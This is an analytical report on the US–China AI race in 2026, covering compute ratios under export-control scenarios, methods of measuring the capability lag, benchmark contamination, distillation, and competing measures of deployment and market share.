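With the American total set at 100 in every case, fast growth in China's chip output adds about 14 units to China's 2030 total under either policy, and so does American permission to rent and buy. Under strict enforcement, China has 6 units if its chip output grows slowly and 20 if it grows quickly. Under the rental policy, it has 20 or 33. Chip output looks far more important under strict enforcement partly because the gap is expressed as a ratio, which fast growth lowers from 17 to 5 under strict enforcement and from 5 to 3 under the rental policy.

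The same ratio of five in 2030 could thus result from two very different situations. China might be relying on American cloud companies, which could cut it off, after failing to expand its own chipmaking. Or it might have lost access to American chips and replaced them with its own, leaving Washington with little left to withhold.

Given the forecasts of Huawei's output, the slower growth looks more likely, at least through 2030. But strict enforcement could make fast growth more likely by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers and state support, so a ratio of 17 may be harder to reach than it looks from Rhodium's table.

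Rhodium's ratio also counts American compute by location but Chinese compute by access, so chips in the United States that Chinese firms rent could count on both sides. This would matter most under the rental policy, which relies on American cloud companies.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

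### One well-supplied laboratory or the national total

Harithas compared China to the weaker side in nuclear deterrence, which doesn't need parity, and argued that one well-supplied laboratory would be enough. He judged that China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size of the largest American training runs at the time, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. He expected keeping up to become much harder by 2030, when a single frontier model might take millions of chips.

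Huawei put more than 100,000 chips at Horinger, but by then Colossus 2 had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. China has only three of the 60 or so very large data centers on Epoch AI's list. Cottier and Bye identified only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China still appears to be further behind in its largest data centers than in total compute. So far, China does not seem to have made up for a smaller total by concentrating its chips more than the United States does.

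It could still try, since matching Colossus 2 would take about a quarter of the 4.4 million H100-equivalents estimated above. The chips wouldn't all have to be in one building. Harithas reports that China is already training models across several data centers. A Chinese laboratory might also rent its largest cluster abroad. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, while the national ratio is nine. The gap between laboratories is presumably smaller because more companies share the American total.

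Heim accepts that China can train competitive models with far less compute. He compares compute to factory equipment, because a company with few production lines can still make one excellent product but can't make many of them. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models and use the rest for experiments and for running models for users. He therefore thinks a country's total compute limits how many laboratories can compete at the frontier, how many approaches they can try, and how many AI "employees" the country can put to work.

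Both positions could be true, because a country could have one laboratory that matches the best in the world and still be unable to serve many customers. Harithas and Heim disagree about which fact matters more, and evidence could favor one view over the other.

If the best-supplied laboratory matters most, its models should keep pace with American ones when it gets a large cluster, even if the national ratio gets worse for China that year. If the total matters most, Chinese companies with excellent models should still have to ration them through high prices, usage limits or slow service, and should ration them less when they get more chips. The November rule offers a test, because it reduces what Chinese companies can rent without removing any chips from China. If a laboratory keeps releasing competitive models but serves fewer customers, that would support both Harithas's claim that China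 can protect one laboratory and Heim's claim that the total restricts use.

That result would not settle whether a few copies of a very good model contribute more to national power than millions of copies in daily use. Once the model exists, a modest amount of compute may be enough to find software flaws. But in AI research, more chips let a laboratory progress faster than a rival with an equally good model. The relevant figure there would be each laboratory's total compute, not the national total or the size of the laboratory's largest cluster. To test this, researchers would need to know how Chinese and American laboratories divide their chips between training, experiments and customers, which companies seldom publish.

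## The gap in model capability

The United States has several times China's computing power, yet most estimates from 2026 put the best American models only two to eight months ahead. People disagree about the gap partly because they express it in different ways, such as points on a test, months of lag or a ratio of ability. A gap that shrinks in months can grow as a ratio.

### Points on a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored as the percentage a model gets right. Suppose an American model scores 95% and a Chinese one 90%. They are only five points apart, but the American model makes half as many mistakes. In a 20-step job where any mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, the American model would succeed 36% of the time and the Chinese one 12%. If the scores were 55% and 50%, the models would make 45 and 50 mistakes per hundred tasks, a difference few users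 would notice.

The best-known figure of 2026 for the gap between the top American and Chinese models is 2.7%, sometimes quoted as percentage points. It comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field. The *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap "has closed almost completely". The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026). The difference of 39 is 2.7% of 1,464.

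That percentage means very little, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction about which answer people will prefer, and the gap would fall to 1.6%. The 39-point difference is more informative because, on the usual scale for such ratings, it implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The Next Web compares the 2026 result with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The gap has certainly narrowed since then, but the two figures are in different units, so we can't use them to calculate by how much.

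A student project, *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue 2026), had the same problem. Its estimates of the gap in early 2026 ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the metric. The largest came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 benchmarks, gave 3–5%. The smallest came from Donahue's own index, which used only scores from independent testers. He thinks it was smallest because it excluded the inflated scores that developers report for their own models. But according to SPAR, the fellowship program that hosted the project, he also found that developers' scores run about five percentage points too high on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If both sides exaggerate equally, removing the exaggeration shouldn't narrow the gap much.

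Some of the nearly fivefold range must come from the scales, since each has its own zero point and spacing. The gap is easier to interpret when converted to time. The best American models scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index, so 3–5% is 4.5 to 7.5 points. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so even a 3–5% gap equals roughly four to six months of progress.

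### Months of lag

To calculate a lag, an analyst takes the best Chinese score so far, looks up when an American model first reached it, and counts the time since then. If U(t) is the best American score up to date t and C(t) is the best Chinese score, the lag is

L(t) = t − (the first date on which U was at least C(t)).

The lag depends only on which model scored higher and when, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change it. That makes it a better measure than a percentage, though it still depends on the choice of tests and dates.

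*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method with an Artificial Analysis index meant for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American model available to the public, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

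The lag had been only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. The lag to that date was 52 days. The same model on the same index was therefore 52, 64 or 93 days behind, depending on the date used.

The lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. A measurement taken on the day of a big Chinese release will therefore be near the lag's lowest point. If one Chinese laboratory released a model every six months, and each was two months behind at release, the lag would climb from two months to eight before the next release and average five. In practice, releases by other Chinese laboratories keep it from climbing that high.

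An analyst can also take each new American record and count the days until a Chinese model matches it. This works well for older records but leaves out those that no Chinese model has matched yet, such as Fable 5.2's record of 368. The average for matched records is therefore too low if the unmatched ones are taking longer.

Extrapolating a lag is even riskier. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* explains the look-back method and makes the forecast in its title. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of three months.

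### Ratios of ability

If some measure of ability doubles every D months, a lag of L months corresponds to a ratio of

R = 2^(L/D).

If ability doubles every six months, a leader six months ahead is twice as able as its rival. If the lag then falls to four months while the doubling time falls to three, the ratio rises to 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, so the rival is further behind in ability despite the shorter lag. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* makes the same point about 2026, when China was fewer months behind than before but "the months are denser now".

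Epoch AI reports that from January 2026 to about May, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight index points. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, models would have taken about seven months to gain eight points. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the leading models were improving faster than before.

The formula requires a measure of ability that can sensibly double. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses the odds of solving a task. It borrows a method from school testing, in which models are the students and benchmark tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and the probability of success is

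p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are therefore e^(a − d), so the ratio between two models' odds is the same on every task. CAISI chooses the values of a and d that best fit all the results, then converts a to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

CAISI (2026) used this method in April to evaluate V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored 800, close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If that difference corresponds to an eight-month lag, the odds must have been doubling about every two months.

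This ratio doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is fourteen times as useful. Another measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish, would probably double at a different rate, so the same eight-month lag would give a different ratio. Software companies need the lag if they want to know how long they have to fix flaws before an equally good Chinese model exists, while a government needs the ratio if it wants to compare what its rival and its own side can do today.

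### Kimi K3 and the readings of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and commentators soon disagreed about whether the United States still had a lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). On Arena's broader ranking of text answers, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

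Other results were less dramatic. K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and Sol. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). This count ignores the size of each win, and Moonshot chose the benchmarks. By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind, and probably six, because it likely did better on benchmarks than in practical use. British and American government testers also found it much worse at hacking than the leading models.

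Shortly before, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had found that another Chinese open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

| Date in 2026 | Chinese model | Lag | Source |
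|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| June | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| July | Kimi K3 | 95 days | Raschka |
| July | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |
| September | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

The lag in the table shrinks from eight months at the top to three at the bottom. Some of that decline is probably real, since CAISI's own estimate fell from eight months to six. But the shortest lags all come from Raschka, who used a different set of tests, and the two estimates for K3 show that the method can matter as much as the date. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models' lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

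Raschka and Mozilla measured open-weight models rather than Chinese models. The two categories overlap heavily, because China's leading laboratories publish the weights of most of their models. But a Chinese company could keep a better model closed, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro for twelve days, and these estimates would not include it.

In late November several outlets mentioned a forecast lag of nine months. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and Parekh describes the American lead as stretching from between three and six months to nine. The longer lag is expected because Washington and the American laboratories acted in the same month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation.

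The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) makes the forecast plausible. It reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In the earlier example of a laboratory, doubling the interval would raise the average lag from five months to eight, even if each new model were still only two months behind at release.

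### Saturated tests and training to the test

When the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure the difference between them. Under CAISI's method, a model with 14 times another's odds of success will solve a task 93% of the time if the weaker model solves it half the time, a gap of 43 points. With the same odds ratio, if the weaker model solves a task 99% of the time, the stronger one will solve it 99.9% of the time, a gap of less than one point.

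CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have this pattern.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of high school competition mathematics | 96–99% | 96–100% | About 1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91% | 96% | 4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | 75% | 81% | 6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42% | 78% | 36 |

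The gap in mathematics scores is smaller than the effect of minor choices by the testers. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to format its answer. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower.

Saturation can't fully explain the difference between the results of the two software tests. If the tests differed only in difficulty, GPT-5.5 would have about the same advantage in odds on both. Its odds of success are about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and five times on PortBench. The comparison is rough because the tests measure somewhat different skills and PortBench gives partial credit. Another important difference is that anyone can download SWE-Bench Verified, while CAISI keeps PortBench secret.

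A developer can raise a model's score on a public test by deliberately training for it, or by letting the questions or close imitations of them into the training data. The score then rises more than the model's ability to solve new problems. The website gleech warns against reading a score of 89% on a mathematics benchmark as an 89% chance of solving an unseen question of the same difficulty.

*How far behind are open models?* provides the best evidence that this distorts the lag. It found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fits the same pattern. It looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek reported, but CAISI found a lag of eight months.

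This is compatible with Donahue's finding that Chinese developers exaggerate their scores no more than American ones do. He compared developers' reported scores with independent scores on the same benchmarks. A model trained to do well on a benchmark does well no matter who runs it, so his method would not detect such training.

If public tests overstate the progress of today's open-weight models by the same four months or so, the lag Raschka measured in December could really be about seven months. This is only a guess, because the index he used may include newer or better-protected tests than the study did. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, reaches a similar judgment from experience. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, he finds open laboratories very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, but thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar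 scores.

CAISI's estimates have weaknesses too. Outsiders can't check a secret test, and the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. The choice of tests matters far more than the statistical margin for V4 Pro, which is 28 points either way, or only about half a month at the pace implied by CAISI's figures.

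Replacing saturated tests with harder ones makes old and new scores hard to compare, so SemiAnalysis compared models only on the leading tests of each period. A rival can close the gap on one generation of tests just as the leader moves on to the next. In December 2024, for example, China's DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 by SemiAnalysis's measure, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models three months earlier, and they soon raised the standard.

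### Models that laboratories have not released

All of these lags are based on when the public or outside testers could use a model. RANE (2026) notes that the July rankings left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the scores in his chart earlier with private models. A speaker quoted in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* thinks American companies probably have more advanced internal systems, because they have far more computing power and capital.

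Secrecy on both sides partly cancels out. If American laboratories have a capability for u months before releasing it and Chinese laboratories for c months, then

true lag = measured lag + u − c.

If u is four months and c is one, a measured lag of three months means the true lag is six. If both are four months, the measured lag is correct. Outsiders know neither number, but u is probably larger. American laboratories held back Mythos for safety reasons, while Chinese companies trying to catch up have good reason to release quickly. A laboratory that uses its unreleased models to develop the next ones also benefits from them long before they appear in any public ranking.

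### Distillation

Chinese developers can narrow the gap by training on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, showing that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an early example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies short of computing power because an American model has to answer a hard question only once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer.

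In September 2026, US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Commerce Department officials had warned Chinese regulators in July that some of this distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

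The same American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic blames both distillation and loopholes in the chip controls, but it sells the models being copied. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The RAND researcher Lennart Heim told TIME, in an article reposted by SemiWiki, that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation, but he didn't call it the main cause.

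The documents show that distillation is widespread, but they don't settle how many months of progress it is worth. K3's first place in Arena's coding tests is hard to explain by copying alone, since K3 beat the models it might have copied. But distillation could make a model look better than it is, because a developer can collect answers to the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that this may be why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks.

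A government worried about how a capability might be used should count it even if a Chinese company copied it. Its origin matters more for judging policy and predicting the future lag. If chip controls slow Chinese laboratories while distillation speeds them up, the lag reflects only the net effect, so it could hold steady even if the controls work quite well. A company that depends heavily on distillation also has to wait for a better American model and needs access to its answers. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

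American companies have recently become better at blocking distillation, which offers a way to test how much it matters. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The delay began before the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, so it is some evidence that distillation matters independently of chips, though it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model. The same person said the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If the lag does reach nine months, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from blocked distillation and how much from lost computing power.

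## Deployment and market share

A model a few months behind the best can do more for a country than a better one if many more people and companies use it. Commentators often merge two measures of use. Deployment is how much AI a country uses in its own economy and armed forces, while market share is how much of the world uses that country's chips, cloud services, models and applications.

A single company's use of AI can raise deployment in one country and market share for another. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the agent answers American travelers, it adds to American deployment and to China's share of the model market.

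### People, factories and robots

More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, over half the population, according to the official count in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that the research firm QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users in May, excluding AI plugins and the assistants that device makers build into their products.

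Neither number measures how much work AI does. The users in QuestMobile's data opened these apps about three times a day, for roughly two minutes each time. In the official survey, 76% of users asked AI questions and 38% used it to process text, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

Figures for companies are more relevant. Chinese officials say that over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) use AI, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). But this percentage counts a factory with one defect-spotting camera the same as a factory that AI largely runs. It also leaves out the smallest manufacturers, which American business surveys usually include, so comparing the two countries' percentages would probably overstate China's adoption relative to America's.

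China's State Council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls these targets vague and hard to quantify. They set a level and a date but don't make clear what is being measured, so the figure for manufacturers doesn't show whether China is on course.

China's lead is largest in factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need little AI, so the count partly reflects how much manufacturing China does. Robots that depend on AI are much rarer. Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November 2026 that robots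 can reliably pick things up but still struggle to thread a needle or take apart a smartphone, according to *Libro azul de Wuzhen* (2026).

The United States may well lead in using AI for office work. Companies get most of their AI through cloud computing, and according to Jeffrey Ding, Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Military use is the hardest to measure because both governments keep much of it secret. Outsiders can sometimes see what an army buys, but not how often soldiers use it or whether it helps them.

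### Tokens processed per day

Models process text as tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words, and handle images and video similarly. Tokens processed per day are a popular measure of deployment because, unlike a count of users, the total rises when the same people use AI more. China's data regulator announced in March 2026 that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, as Fortune (2026) reported. In early 2024 the figure was 100 billion, according to an interview posted by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026).

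Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, or about 105 trillion a day. That was about three quarters of the daily total for all of China two months earlier. Google's total covers all its products and users around the world, so this does not compare the United States with China.

China's total daily token use is also uncertain. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put it above 500 trillion in June, 3.6 times the March figure. In the previous quarter it had grown by only 40%, from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March. Either use grew much faster in the spring or the June figure includes more kinds of processing. An official report presented in November still gave the March figure.

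More tokens don't necessarily mean more useful work. An analyst quoted in *Libro azul de Wuzhen* points out that making a short AI drama can take many more tokens than writing an article. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also read the same material repeatedly. For example, an agent that reads a 10,000-token file at each of 20 steps processes at least 200,000 tokens. If a better agent gets the same result by reading the file once, using 10,000 tokens, deployment measured in tokens appears to fall by 95%.

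The same problem affects figures for American companies. Between March and May 2026, Google's internal use of AI for software development rose from half a trillion tokens a day to more than three trillion, but its engineers probably didn't get six times as much done.

### Whether fast adoption can make up for a lag

Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and services, and are not trying to build AI with human-level general abilities. If Chinese companies put new models to use faster than American companies do, they could get more out of slightly worse models. Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028 includes this possibility.

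The arithmetic is the same for companies as for armies. Suppose American companies need 18 months to put a new capability to use and Chinese companies need 12. If Chinese models are four months behind American ones, Chinese companies start using the capability two months before American companies do. If Chinese models are two years behind, Chinese companies start using it 18 months after American companies do.

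If American companies take less time to adopt an AI model than China takes to match it, they stay ahead even if Chinese companies adopt theirs instantly. A two-year lag is therefore decisive for uses that American companies adopt in less than two years, such as finding flaws in software. It may not be decisive for slower changes. If American manufacturers took five years to reorganize their factories around AI and Chinese ones took two, the Chinese would finish a year earlier despite a two-year lag.

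A lag also matters less where an older model is good enough. A Chinese official told reporters that AI cameras inspect products more than six times as efficiently as human inspectors, and a factory doesn't need the latest model for that. Rhodium Group finds that companies increasingly reserve frontier models for their most complex work and give routine tasks to cheap open-weight ones.

China's shortage of computing power may limit its deployment more than the lag does. Lennart Heim suggests in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the true measure of AI leadership might be the ability to use AI throughout an economy, which he expects to favor the country with more chips. Rhodium Group says that spreading AI agents across China would take a massive expansion of its data centers. But Chinese officials reported this summer that the country's computing facilities were running at 71% of capacity,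 which doesn't look like an outright shortage. Some of the idle chips may be too old or too scattered to run large models well.

### Krishnan's criterion

In September 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, said of the race with China that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, known in the industry as the American stack. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) also quotes him as saying that the world should not be using "Chinese models or Chinese chips".

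This is a better success criterion than "as large of a lead as possible", because "most of the world" implies more than half. But it has no baseline or date, and it is unclear what quantity to measure. Krishnan suggested that one way to calculate market share might be to track the tokens that models process. Axios considered this aspirational because Chinese use is particularly hard to measure.

Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide which country gets credit for each token. Suppose the world has only three customers, who each process the same number of tokens. A Brazilian bank runs Qwen on Nvidia chips, a German insurer uses Anthropic's Claude on American chips, and a Chinese retailer runs DeepSeek on Huawei chips. The American share is two thirds when counted by chip and one third when counted by model. Whether Krishnan's goal is met depends on which method is used, and he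 didn't specify one.

The best public data on token use outside China come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026 and later processed more than four times as many tokens, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. The blog post *China's AI Models Just Overtook the US in Usage* argues that users in China don't explain the shift, because American developers are the largest group of users.

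But OpenRouter is a small and unusual sample. It handles about 3 trillion tokens a day, according to the same post. Developers who bought access directly from Google were processing about nine times as many in May, and by October their traffic had grown by two thirds, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. OpenRouter's users want to compare models and switch between them easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than companies with long contracts. Free offers also distort the figures. Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in weekly volume to free access to two models, one from China's Tencent and one from Nvidia.

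Tokens also differ in price. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25, about 89 times as much. If customers bought four million tokens from DeepSeek for every million from Anthropic at these prices, DeepSeek would have 80% of the tokens and about 4% of the revenue. These two models are far apart in price, so the real gap between token share and revenue share is smaller, but a country could still lead easily on one measure and trail badly on the other.

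### Shares at each layer

The result of the race depends on which part of the stack one looks at and how one measures it.

| Layer | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales in China | Chinese makers had nearly 41% in 2025; Nvidia had 90% or more before 2023 | Chan |
| Chips | Huawei's exports | Very few, despite attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia | Rhodium Group |
| Cloud | Spending on data centers, 2025 | American companies spent ten times as much as Chinese ones | Rhodium Group |
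| Models | Downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Chinese models ahead of American ones | Chan |
| Models | Direct revenue | American companies far ahead | Chan |
| Models | Tokens on OpenRouter, 2026 | Chinese models had over four times the American volume | Sinolytics |

Washington restricted what Nvidia could sell in China, and in September 2025 Beijing told its big technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia. The company's falling share there therefore doesn't show that buyers prefer Huawei, which accounted for about half of the Chinese chips sold. Outside China, American pressure helps keep Huawei's share near zero. Washington has made some trade deals conditional on following its export controls, and it considers using Huawei's chips a violation of those controls.

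In cloud services, Rhodium Group finds that Chinese companies are almost completely sidelined abroad, while Chan says Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding in emerging markets. Both can be right, since a company with very few foreign customers can expand quickly and still have a tiny share. American cloud companies are growing fast too. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That alone doesn't mean Google gained market share, because its rivals' sales may have doubled as well.

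China's open-weight models have been successful, but the extent of their success is hard to measure. Officials say Chinese open models have had more than ten billion downloads worldwide. That is more than one for every person alive, so automated systems must account for many of them. A company can also download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers without anyone outside the company knowing. Most leading American models are available only through paid services, so they barely appear in download counts.

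Google's Gemini app reached a billion users in October 2026. Doubao, the most popular AI app in China, had 382 million monthly users in May. Doubao's count covers the Chinese market, so it measures deployment in China. Gemini's count combines American deployment with sales to other countries, excluding mainland China, where Google doesn't offer the app.

Rhodium Group argues that looking only at chips, models and applications overstates the United States' position. Rhodium divides the AI stack into eight layers, including raw materials, energy, telecommunications networks and devices such as drones and industrial robots. It ranks China ahead in energy and as the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials it considers critical. However, Rhodium compares China with the United States and a large group of its allies combined. An "American" AI chip usually comes from a Taiwanese factory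 and contains memory from South Korea, whose two big producers make about 85% of the type it needs. Krishnan's American stack is partly made by allies, and its market share depends on their continued cooperation.

### The case for selling more

Revenue from a large market share could help a country stay ahead by paying for research. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the American market alone is too small to fund the development of each new generation of chips. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss when the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025. ITIF also thinks that frequent rule changes push foreign customers toward Chinese suppliers. Krishnan adds that each Nvidia chip sold in China takes revenue from Huawei, which then has less to spend on catching up.

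Both arguments depend on how scarce chips are. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, selling one to China means not selling it to someone else, and its revenue hardly changes. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), Huawei was making about 805,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted. If Huawei can also sell every chip it makes, it doesn't lose much when Nvidia sells to China, unless the competition forces it to lower its prices.

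The argument is stronger over a longer period. Like Ding, Chan thinks the controls may speed up the development of China's chip industry, and he notes that Chinese laboratories now work closely with Huawei and other local chipmakers. If those chipmakers someday have chips to spare, losing customers to Nvidia will hurt them, but by then Beijing may not allow Nvidia to compete. As Axios points out, the administration also weakened its case by demanding a share of Nvidia's sales to China, because if export revenue pays for research, taking some of it leaves less for research.

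Market share can also turn a company's product into a standard. Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. A laboratory that has written its programs for CUDA must spend time and money to switch to another company's chips. Every new Nvidia customer gives developers another reason to learn CUDA. This advantage isn't permanent, and Huawei has designed its latest chips to be more compatible with CUDA to make switching easier.

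China is trying to set standards in other layers. Rhodium Group describes a strategy of proving a technology at home, such as wireless networks for factories, and then using that success to shape international standards in favor of Chinese companies. Under this strategy, wide deployment at home leads to market share, so a country could gain influence abroad even if it sells little there at first.

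### Whether chip exports spread American models

Krishnan's strategy assumes that the layers support one another, so a country that buys American chips is more likely to use American models. Supporters often cite Huawei's success in selling 5G networks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said other countries bought from Huawei because the United States failed to offer a suitable package. David Sacks, another Trump adviser, warned that China was exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek models, and that the United States would lose large parts of the world if it didn't make its own stack as easy to buy.

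AI Frontiers rejects the comparison because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software, while an Nvidia chip can run almost any model. Of 103 Chinese AI models made in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, so the US can supply nearly all the chips without having any share of the models. Huawei was also not exporting AI chips at the time, so Sacks's warning was at least premature.

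Selling chips may even reduce the American share of the model market. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued this at the event where Krishnan spoke, saying that American chips help Chinese companies improve their models. AI Frontiers adds that companies and governments that buy their own chips often prefer open-weight models, because they can modify them and run them privately, and that most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Anthropic competes with those models, but some supporters of exports share the concern. Dean Ball, the main author of the executive order on exporting the American stack, acknowledged that Washington could subsidize data centers abroad "only to find" them running Chinese models.

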